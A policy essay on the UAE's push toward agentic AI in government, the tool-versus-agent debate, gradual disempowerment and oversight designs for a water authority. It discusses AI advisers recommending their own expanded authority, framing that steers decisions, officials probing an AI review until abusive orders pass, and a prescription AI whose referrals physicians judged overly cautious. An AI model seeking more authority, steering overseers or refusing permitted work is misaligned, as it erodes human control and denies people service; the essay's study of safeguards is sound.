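The November strategy aims to halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of their results by 90%. A department that already gets 90% of its decisions right cannot raise that figure by 90%. The target would make sense if it meant removing 90% of errors, which would leave that department with one mistake in every 100 decisions.

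The official language has also become milder. In April the plan was for autonomous decision-making, while the November strategy refers to models "supported by" agentic AI. The strategy's Arabic name refers to "assistant" AI, as in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026). This may only reflect translation, but a system that assists an official needs different safeguards from one that decides alone.

### Tools and agents

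Holden Karnofsky, then a director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case for advisory AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He distinguished between tools and agents, both of which calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then shows the user the calculation, along with the likely consequences and other good options, while an agent carries out the action.

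Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Drivers who dislike the route can choose another, and the software has no reason to trick them. He thought that almost all software could work this way, and that very advanced AI probably could too, which would make it extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

But if a programmer can turn an agent into a tool by replacing one instruction, someone else can turn it back just as easily. Karnofsky also accepted that a tool could gradually get more freedom to collect data, skipping particular human checks once experience showed this was safe. That is sensible for any single check, but a government that applied the same reasoning to one approval after another would end up with an agent.

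The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people to let advisory systems act on their own. As software speeds up the other steps in a process, the human step takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a Cabinet decision takes ten days: six for staff to research and draft, and four for ministers to read and discuss. An AI system that does the staff's work ten times as fast cuts the total to 4.6 days, 87% of which is the ministers' time. Making the AI ten times faster again would save about half a day, while halving the ministers' time would save two days.

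In this example, the government can meet its target of halving the time without rushing the ministers. If the ministers needed six of the original ten days for review, the government could not meet the target without shortening that review, however much the AI improved.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn. For example, a medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often answer a question with far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. Similarly, a drought model that can order extra river measurements where it is most uncertain should make better forecasts than one that has to use whatever data it gets. Karnofsky answers that a tool can recommend collecting the data and explain why. This keeps a person in charge but adds some delay.

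*Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI system built only to give advice may recommend that it be allowed to act, because the best plan for reaching a goal uses the available resources well, and a capable AI system is one of them. If ministers ask an AI advisor how to halve the time their departments take, it may well propose giving more work to AI. The proposal could be sincere and correct, but ministers would still need to judge it for themselves.

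Companies have largely moved toward agents, as Gwern expected. AI laboratories are building them because they make business sense and users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It. But a government can still buy an agent without giving it the power to issue decisions.

### Pressures and resistance in the UAE

The clearest pressure towards automation comes from the prime minister, who said in April that the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopted the new systems. A minister who kept a slow human check for good reasons could therefore look like a poor performer. Ministers also lead the teams that set the targets and indicators for judging the change. This gives them a reason to automate easy procedures first, which would be safer, but also to overstate their progress.

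Suppliers add commercial pressure. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that seventeen Emirati and foreign partners have joined FedAI. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reports that nine technology companies are supporting the training of more than 80,000 government employees. These suppliers may give good advice, but they are unlikely to gain from advising a ministry to use less AI.

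Competition between governments is weaker than Gwern's argument requires. His strongest examples come from financial trading and war, where a slower participant can lose within seconds. A ministry has no rival offering the same permits. The UAE does compete with other countries for investment, and its stated aim is to have the fastest government, but a country can also attract investors with well-made laws. Much of the pressure therefore comes from a deadline the government set itself and could extend.

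Karnofsky responded to the argument that people would build agents in a race for power by saying that such people would be ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe systems. Governments can do this to companies by law, but it is harder when the government itself makes the rules, sets the deadline and runs the systems.

Several things still make a shift to automatic decisions less likely. The white paper commits the government to human authority over lawmaking, though this commitment does not clearly extend to the services in the April plan. The project will proceed in phases, with performance assessments along the way. The Cabinet's AI advisors can use only approved sources, much as Karnofsky's tool uses fixed data. This restriction may make their advice worse, as Gwern would predict, but it also limits what they can do without permission.

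Gwern accepts that legal rules, unusual cases and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents. He also mentions failures that affect many systems at once, such as an attack on a whole fleet of drones. This risk matters more with FedAI, because ministries will share a platform with a single point of access. The single point of access should make the agents easier to protect and switch off, but a fault there could disrupt many departments on the same day.

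So far there is no public evidence that the UAE has turned an advisory system into an automatic one. The April plan added automatic systems alongside the advisory ones. A change would most likely show up in the rules for issuing Cabinet decisions, for example if they allowed a recommendation to take effect once a deadline passed.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If AI takes over that work, institutions can neglect people with fewer consequences for themselves. Losses in one area then make losses in another more likely, since people with less economic power also have less political influence. This can happen without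 any AI system seeking power, and each replacement may look sensible on its own.

Critics reply that AI systems that faithfully serve their users could warn them about the trend and help them resist it. But a company or country that heeds the warning could still lose to one that doesn't. Critics also argue that those who own or command the AI systems would keep their power while everyone else lost theirs. The main danger would then be a concentration of power among a few people, not a loss of power by humanity as a whole.

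The Emirati case fits this second objection better than the original argument. The UAE's rulers are not elected, and oil has long paid for much of the state, so most residents already had little of this leverage. If AI agents take over half of the government's work, the rulers will depend less on officials who might question or delay an order. That would strengthen the rulers, at least at first. The government has promised to train its employees to work with AI, so their influence may fall less than the automation target suggests.

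The UAE also shows that advisers do not always gain power. Its Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected through an electoral college, has discussed draft laws since 1972 without gaining the power to block them. An AI adviser has an advantage over the council because following its advice saves ministers time, while debating a bill with the council takes time.

### How advice gains power

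An adviser that chooses the options has power over the decision. Suppose an AI adviser considers 40 ways to save water and shows a minister three. The minister has full authority to choose among the three, but in practice has no say over the other 37. Mondaq's legal commentary *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* calls the UAE's human lawmakers "sovereign editors" of AI-assisted legislation, but an editor with final authority over a text still usually starts from someone else's draft.

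Framing can influence the choice without any false statement. In the water authority's forecast, a hosepipe ban lowers the chance of a shortage from 12% to 4%. An advisor could truthfully put this in at least three ways:

- A ban cuts the risk of a shortage by two-thirds.
- Even without a ban, there is an 88% chance of avoiding a shortage.
- In 92 of 100 such summers, a ban would make no difference to whether a shortage happens.

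The wording of a summary can make a ban sound necessary or excessive. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary may leave out an important drawback or present a plan in the most attractive light. This can happen without any intent to mislead, since every summary leaves something out. Officials could reduce the effect by requiring in advance that every option be presented with the same kinds of figures in the same order.

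Advice also becomes more powerful when many people follow the same source. Gwern points out that Google Maps directions can change traffic across a city and make some roads worse. Each driver is free to ignore them, but enough drivers follow them to have this effect. The UAE's AI advisors could have a similar effect if they assessed every proposal that went to the Cabinet using the same assumptions. A weakness that would otherwise have affected one ministry's report could then skew policy in every ministry.

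The Cabinet's advisors will also follow up on decisions and their implementation. If the same system recommends a policy and reports on its results, ministers may never see the evidence that the recommendation was wrong. An audit office that collects its own data would give ministers an independent check.

An advisory system gains power most slowly through the loss of skill within government. To reject its analysis with confidence, a ministry needs people who can produce a different one. Gwern warns that people who rely on AI lose this ability, just as drivers who always follow satellite directions lose the ability to navigate. The balance between human and machine can change quickly, as it did in chess. When people played with computer help, good human judgement once made a large difference, but by about 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from exploiting the human partners' mistakes.

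Evidence about drivers and chess players is weak evidence about civil servants, who negotiate and interpret laws as well as calculate. But an office can lose a skill even if no individual does. Suppose a ministry has 20 analysts who learned to forecast without AI, and 10% of those remaining leave each year. If all their replacements learn only with AI, about seven analysts who learned without it will be left after ten years. The ministry may not notice the loss until the system fails or the supplier raises its price.

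The UAE's training programme covers everyone from ministers to new recruits, and it should help officials use AI agents and recognise some of the agents' errors. It is less clear whether the programme will preserve officials' ability to work without AI. To keep that ability, they would need to continue doing some analyses themselves and compare them with the system's.

### When a new government inherits the system

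Rules that make AI accountable can also help a later government abuse it. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) models mathematically how this could happen. AI systems give uncertain answers, so officials have to add thresholds, standard reasons and records before they can defend using the systems in court. These additions make decisions easier to check, but they also create a stable boundary, which Peterson calls the *alignment surface*, between actions that pass review and those it flags.

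Suppose new leaders want to use a regulator against their opponents. In an ordinary agency they would have to persuade many officials, some of whom might refuse or talk to the press. If the agency relies on an AI review, the leaders can submit an order, see why the review flags it, change the wording and try again. Eventually they may find a version that passes and still harms their opponents.

In the case of the cancelled humanities grants, ChatGPT's explanations became evidence of discrimination. With an automated legal check, officials could have rewritten the explanations until they passed, then cut the same grants. Discrimination would then have been harder to prove, unless the government had kept every version.

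In a simple form of Peterson's model, the chance that at least one abusive action succeeds is

chance of success = 1 − (1 − a × b)^(M × N)

where *a* is the chance that one attempt passes review and could do serious harm, and *b* is the chance that it then lasts long enough to matter. M is the number of attempts at each decision point, and N is the number of decision points that use the system. Suppose *a* is 1% and *b* is 50%:

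| Situation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 attempts at each of 20 decision points | 63% |
| 10 attempts at each of 10 decision points | 39% |
| 2 attempts at each of 20 decision points | 18% |
| 10 attempts at each of 20 decision points, with faster courts that lower *b* to 10% | 18% |

These invented figures show why Peterson recommends limiting how many versions officials can test and giving courts the means to reverse abuses quickly. He also wants to separate the people who evaluate a proposal from those who implement it, so that leaders learn less from each attempt. The formula treats attempts as independent, but if agencies share software, a trick that works in one may work in others, so the formula understates the danger.

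Peterson also finds that standardising the review can reduce risk at first and increase it later. Early rules deter open lawbreaking because they make it easy to detect. Further rules add less protection but make the review more predictable for insiders. Another set of invented figures shows the pattern:

| Standardisation of the review | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that lawful-looking abuse succeeds | Chance that either succeeds |
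|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| High | 15% | 35% | 45% |

Peterson distinguishes records that help courts and auditors, which reduce risk, from predictable feedback that helps insiders, which increases it. A government can keep the records and restrict the feedback, but reforms often increase both at once.

A government under budget pressure may expand its use of AI faster than it can hire auditors or strengthen the courts. When the pressure passes, later governments inherit services that depend on the system. They may repair part of the system but stop when further repairs cost more than they seem to be worth.

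Peterson predicts that where agencies rely heavily on standardised AI procedures, contested actions will pass review more often after a change of government. The effect should be weaker where AI only advises. The model has not been tested against real changes of government, and some of its results follow directly from its assumptions. Peterson assumes that a more standardised review is easier to exploit, but clearer rules might instead settle disputed cases and leave less room for abuse. He shows that the effect weakens or disappears if they do so fast enough.

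The UAE's rulers cannot be voted out, so Peterson's main scenario does not apply there directly. A similar problem could still arise between ministries. A ministry that wants Cabinet approval could test draft after draft on the AI advisors until they recommended its proposal, and ministers would see only the favourable final report. The Cabinet could make this harder by limiting how many drafts a ministry may test and attaching the earlier assessments to the final one.

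## A worked workflow with review, deliberation and automatic steps

A water authority could combine a citizens' assembly, an AI forecasting system, human review and an automatic hosepipe ban in one yearly cycle. This example is untested, and its figures, deadlines and job titles are invented. It assumes that the authority has a publicly elected board and that the law lets the board approve a ban in advance. English water companies have no such board, and the law might not let them approve a ban in advance.

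### One year at the water authority

The authority publishes the name of the person in each post, so that somebody answers for every step.

| Step | Input | Output | Time limit | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the values | Evidence on past bans and shortages | The number of bans worth accepting to avoid a shortage, and a limit on risk | Four months, ending in November | Head of the assembly's independent secretariat |
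| Adopt them | The assembly's report | A public vote on both figures and on the threshold for a ban | 31 January | Chair of the board |
| Forecast | Storage, river flows, soil moisture, weather forecasts | The chance of a serious shortage under each option | Noon every Monday, March to September | Chief forecaster |
| Recommend | The forecasts and the adopted figures | One option, with the expected cost of all three | 1 p.m. the same day | Manager of the AI system |
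| Review | The recommendation, a second forecast, local knowledge | Approval or a stop, with a reason | 48 hours | Drought director |
| Start a ban | Two Mondays in a row above the threshold, and no stop | A public notice, then the ban | Notice on Thursday, ban a week later | Head of operations |
| Decide on rationing | The recommendation and the director's report | A recorded vote | 72 hours | Chair of the board |
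| Monitor and reverse | Water use, storage, complaints | A decision to keep or lift the restriction | Weekly, with a full report in November | Head of monitoring |

Suppose the assembly would accept 30 summers of bans to avoid one serious shortage. As before, that puts the cost of a shortage at £60 million and makes a ban worthwhile when the risk is above 5%. Members also say the risk should not exceed 10% once restrictions are in force. The assembly needs to meet only every few years, but the board votes each January on whether to keep the assembly's figures.

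On two Mondays in May, the system forecasts the same risks as in the earlier example, including 12% with no action. The expected costs are now £7.2 million for no action, £4.4 million for a ban and £15.6 million for rationing, so it recommends a ban. The drought director has until Wednesday to look for mistakes, and if she does nothing, the ban goes ahead. She can stop it if she finds a broken gauge, but if she thinks the £60 million figure used to calculate the expected costs is too high, she has to take that to the board.

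By July the risk with no action has risen to 36%. The ban would reduce it to 12%, which is still over the assembly's limit, and rationing would reduce it to 3%. But the ban is cheaper, at £9.2 million against £16.8 million, and on cost alone rationing would not be worthwhile until the risk with no action reached about 87%. The assembly's limit therefore favours rationing, while its cost figures favour the ban. Because of this conflict, a breach of the limit obliges the board to meet and vote, but not to ration, and the water stays on if the vote fails or never happens.

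### Five tests for automatic action

Whether an action should start without a new decision depends on how easily the authority can reverse it, how much harm a mistake would do, how fast it must happen, how much it involves value judgments, and how soon anyone can check the results.

| Test | Hosepipe ban | Rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Yes, within days, though lost trade is gone | The supply returns quickly, but harm to a patient may be permanent |
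| Harm from a mistake | At most about £2 million | About £15 million, and danger to people who are ill |
| Speed needed | Days or weeks | Days or weeks |
| Values still to settle | Few, once the board has adopted the figures | Many, including which streets lose water first |
| Results soon visible? | Water use within a fortnight, but not whether the ban prevented a shortage | Water use within days, harm to health more slowly |

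The ban qualifies for automation mainly because a mistake would do little harm and would not last long. Automating it also means that politicians who want to delay an unpopular measure have to do so openly, as with Sweden's pension brake. Speed is a weak reason to automate it, since reservoirs fall over weeks and a board can meet in three days.

Rationing fails the tests for harm and values, and doing well on the other tests can't make up for that. The answer could change in a different emergency. If a sensor detected poison in a water main, waiting an hour for a vote could be more dangerous than a false alarm, so an automatic valve might be right even though it cuts off the supply.

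The Edwards Aquifer Authority, a public body in Texas, already restricts groundwater pumping at preset thresholds. It has a 15-member elected board and manages groundwater for about 2.5 million people, according to the Groundwater Project's *Edwards Aquifer Authority*. On 6 August 2026, the ten-day average level at an index well fell within the range for the second stage of restrictions. This cut the amount that permit holders may pump by 30%, according to the authority's *EAA Declares an Increase to Stage 2 Permit Reductions* (2026). A brief mistake does little damage because the authority applies the cut in proportion to the number of days a stage lasts. For example, 73 days at this stage would reduce a permit holder's water for the year by about 6%.

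The Texan rule is also easy to reverse, perhaps too easy. The Edwards Aquifer Authority declared its fifth stage on 23 May 2025, when the average stood at 624.7 feet above sea level, according to its *EAA Declares an Increase to Stage 5 Permit Reductions* (2025). Six days later the average was 625.2 feet and the authority returned to the fourth stage, as the San Marcos Daily Record's *EAA declares decrease to stage 4 permit reductions for San Antonio Pool* (2025) reports. Households would struggle to follow a hosepipe ban that changed this quickly. The water authority can avoid this by starting a ban above 5% but lifting it only after two weeks below 3%.

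The Texan triggers use measurements, not forecasts, and need no AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) urges officials to ask whether to use AI at all before they ask how. For the water authority, that means comparing the system with a simple rule based on how full the reservoirs are. A forecast can give earlier warning, but the authority should use the simple rule unless the forecast leads to better decisions.

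### Trial periods

During the trial period, the system makes recommendations every Monday, but nobody acts on them. Officials manage the drought by their existing methods, and the authority later compares what they did with what the system recommended.

Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, went through a long trial of this kind. Its operating manual dated from the 1950s and required operators to release water to make room for floods, regardless of the forecast. In 2013 they released water after two large storms, and one of the driest years on record followed, according to Maven's Notebook's *Forecast informed reservoir operations*.

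The Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) describes how researchers first ran virtual trials using forecasts for past storms. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, then temporarily let operators depart from the manual. With the new method, operators stored more water in both 2019, a fairly wet year, and 2020, the third driest in 127 years. The gain in 2020 was 19%, or more than 11,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres).

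The evaluation used 16 measures to compare the existing rules with four ways of using forecasts. PreventionWeb's *New report confirms benefits of forecast-informed reservoir operations at Lake Mendocino* gives estimated benefits of $9.4 million a year, with gains in every area examined except hydropower. This is good evidence for using forecasts, but the gains are estimates, and two years is too short to learn much about a flood expected once in a century.

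The Corps made the change permanent in October 2025, eight years after the programme began at the lake. Even now, operators may hold the extra water only "at USACE discretion", so the forecast remains advisory and the Corps decides.

As well as holding a live trial, a water authority should run the system on about 30 past summers, giving it only the information that officials had at the time. If the risk crosses the threshold in one summer out of five, there is a 64% chance that a two-year trial will not include such a summer.

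### Widening authority in stages

After the trial, the authority can let the system start publicity campaigns on its own. A year or two later, it can let the system impose hosepipe bans as well. The board sets the conditions for each stage in advance and votes on whether the system has met them. If the system later fails them, it returns to the previous stage without a vote.

Utah is testing this approach in medicine. In its pilot with Doctronic, an AI system handles renewal requests for about 190 common prescriptions. In the first phase, a physician must authorise every renewal. In the second, Doctronic will check 10% of cases, and in the third it will check cases at random, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

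In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The other 9% went to a second physician. Counting these second opinions, at least one physician agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. That figure is favorable to the AI because a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

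The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update from about three months into the pilot, mentions neither serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefit. The state had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so it has not yet shown whether less checking is safe.

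Before moving to the next stage, an agency should consider how many cases it has reviewed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians were due to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. If they found no serious mistakes in 250 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a newer pilot in which another company's AI writes new acne prescriptions. A physician approves each one for only the first 100 patients, so a serious mistake rate of 3% could go undetected. That may be acceptable for acne cream. A water authority won't see 100 droughts, so it has to rely more on past data and exercises, and should give the AI only limited powers.

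A method that succeeds in one place doesn't have to be given the same authority in another. After Lake Mendocino, the same partners started again at nearby Lake Sonoma in 2023 with minor, temporary departures from its manual. Sonoma Water reports that these have increased storage by 8% and that the partners aim to update the manual by 2030.

### Automatic expiry

The board's approval of the trigger lapses every 31 January unless members renew it. If it lapses, the system goes back to giving advice. The date falls in winter so that approval doesn't run out in the middle of a drought.

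Deseret News (2026) reported in January that Utah's agreement with Doctronic lasts 12 months. It is too early to tell whether the deadline will prompt a serious review or a routine extension.

There is better evidence of what happens without an expiry date. The flood rules at Lake Mendocino stayed the same for 66 years, although the Corps updated other parts of the manual twice. California's Department of Water Resources, which runs the state's largest water system, intended to update its 2010 drought plan every five years. The California State Auditor's *Department of Water Resources* (2023) found that the department had not done so by 2023. If the plan had lapsed in 2015, the department would have had to write a new one or openly go without one.

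### The power to stop

The drought director and the auditor can each suspend the automatic ban without first proving that something is wrong. During a suspension, the system only makes recommendations. A ban already in force continues for seven days while the board decides whether to keep it, so that a software fault doesn't switch restrictions off overnight. Only the board can restart the automatic step.

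The Utah Medical Licensing Board had no such power. In April 2026 it strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted it and warning that patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state's AI office replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation in the first phase, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The pilot continued, and the office later set up a joint working group with the board.

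The office's answer was reasonable for the first phase but will be weaker once physicians check only a sample. Nobody suspended the pilot, so it offers no evidence on how well a stop power works. It does show that one body can have the expertise while another has the stop power, which is why the water authority gives that power to two people who see the forecasts.

Some limits work without anyone intervening. Utah's system has hard stops that prevent it from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation. The water authority can set similar limits by giving its software no access to the valves or to the page where the authority publishes rationing notices.

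### The decision log

Each Monday's log entry records the model's version, its data, the forecast for every option and the figure used for a shortage. It also records the director's own estimate, which she makes before seeing the system's, and her decision and the reason for it. The head of monitoring later adds what happened. The log includes weeks in which the system recommended nothing, because otherwise there would be no record of a ban it missed.

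Poor records at California's Department of Water Resources left the auditor unable to tell whether some water releases were necessary. The auditor examined 14 months of releases from Lake Oroville, the largest reservoir in the state's system. In nine of those months, the department released more than the required minimum without properly recording why it needed that amount. In October 2020, for example, it released about 153,000 acre-feet, roughly twice the minimum. The extra water may have been needed to keep salt out of the river delta downstream, but a manager had to "piece together" the reasons from data on rainfall and pumping.

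The department considered its records adequate and argued that hindsight about one release has limited value because the same conditions don't always return. That is true of a single release, but reasons recorded over many releases can show whether staff keep making the same mistake. The department also wrote fuller explanations when it had to send them to someone, and the most detailed were in letters telling the state's water regulator that it had missed a standard. This is modest evidence for sending the log to an outside reader.

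### Appeals

A ban covers the whole district, so most appeals would be requests for exemption, for example from a disabled gardener or someone who washes cars for a living. An official who had no part in starting the ban answers within five working days. If several people report the same problem, the official passes it to the drought director, because the rule itself may be faulty.

An appeal that people must start themselves can be nearly useless, as South Africa's grant system suggests. Utah's pilot sends cases to a physician without waiting for a complaint. The AI declined to recommend renewal in 28% of requests, and physicians judged 31% of its clinical referrals overly cautious. Without that review, the patients whose referrals were overly cautious might have gone without a suitable renewal or had to argue for one. New Zealand's accident insurer similarly uses a model that either accepts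 a claim or holds it for a person to assess, according to johnielb. The water authority could let software grant simple exemptions but leave every refusal to an official.

### Independent audit

Each winter, an auditor who reports to the public, not to the board, checks the log, the forecasts and a sample of appeals. The California audit indicates what such a check can achieve. A year later, the department had fully carried out four of the audit's six main recommendations, including regular checks on the accuracy of its forecasts, according to the California Legislature's *SB 224* (2025).

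The other two were the most important for an automatic system. The department said its new forecasting model was five to ten years away because of budget constraints, and it could not show that it had fully adopted a policy for recording its decisions. Legislators passed a bill to require both by January 2027, but the governor vetoed it, and the bill finally failed on 2 March 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 224* (2025). Auditors may be unable to make anyone fix the faults they find. The water authority could address this by barring the board from renewing the trigger at its expiry date while a serious audit finding remains open.

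### A forecast that fails after a dry winter

Suppose a dry winter is followed by ordinary spring rain. The model predicts river flow from rainfall, based on data from past years. This year the parched soil absorbs much of the water, so less reaches the reservoirs. The model estimates a 3% risk of a shortage when the true risk is 12%. No ban starts, so the authority's expected cost is £2.8 million higher than it would have been with a ban.

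California's forecasters made a similar mistake in 2021, when dry soil absorbed much of the melting snow. Actual runoff from April to July in the Sacramento and San Joaquin valleys was 3.5 million acre-feet, and the state auditor gives these central forecasts:

| Month of forecast | Forecast, in millions of acre-feet | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| February | 7.0 | 100% |
| March | 6.0 | 71% |
| April | 5.7 | 63% |
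| May | 4.0 | 14% |

The department also published a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. In April, even the bottom of that range was too high. The snowpack had been 60% of average, yet major rivers carried about as little water as in 2015, when the snowpack had been 5% of average, according to the California Department of Water Resources' *Water Year 2021* (2021).

In the water authority's cycle, the forecasting step should catch this. Each Monday the chief forecaster compares actual river flow with the range the model predicted a month earlier, and the model's risk estimate with that of a second model built differently. If flow stays below the range for two weeks, or only one model puts the risk above 5%, the automatic step stops and the board has 72 hours to decide whether to impose a ban.

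California's forecasters noticed that a federal forecasting office's model gave much lower figures than theirs, and in March 2021 they emailed the office to ask why. The office explained that its model took account of the unusually dry soil. The California department had no rule for what to do with such a warning. It tried to adjust its own model, but the model could not easily use soil data, and the April forecast was still far too high.

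The water authority could still miss the fault in several ways. The chief forecaster might check rainfall instead of river flow. KSL's *Utah's 'truly strange' 2026 water year has ended. What happens next?* (2026) reports that Utah's mountain precipitation was close to normal in the year to September 2026, but CBS News' *After the West's historic snow drought, spring could bring water shortages* (2026) reports a severe snow drought in the western United States. The second model might share the fault. In 2021, the federal office also overestimated runoff, though it corrected its estimate sooner. The forecast range might be so wide that almost any result falls within it. In February 2021, California's range for the San Joaquin Valley covered three official categories of year, from "critical" to "below normal".

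The drought director is the next person who could catch the mistake, but a recommendation to do nothing is easy to approve. She may know from farmers that the ground is very hard, but she has little reason to mention it if no ban is proposed, so she has to sign off even in weeks when the recommendation is to do nothing.

Checking only whether the trigger gave the right answer can also hide a bad forecast. California uses its forecasts to classify each year, and the category determines how much water must flow through the delta. The 2021 error did not change the category because the department already expected the year to fall in the lowest one. If the year had started slightly wetter, the same error could have forced reservoirs to release water they needed.

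It did have that effect on one local supplier, the El Dorado Irrigation District, whose licence ties the minimum flow below its dams to the state's central forecast. Because the April forecast was too high, the district had to let water pass it could otherwise have stored. Its director of operations put the loss at 925 acre-feet, enough for about 2,750 households for a year. The water authority's stop power covers this case because a licence condition that follows a forecast is also an automatic trigger.

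The November report is the last chance to find the fault, and the outcome alone probably won't reveal it. With a true risk of 12%, there is an 88% chance that no shortage happens. The model's 3% forecast would then look accurate, and the board could renew the trigger in January with the fault still in place. The river gauges would show the error even without a shortage, so the report has to compare forecast flow with actual flow.
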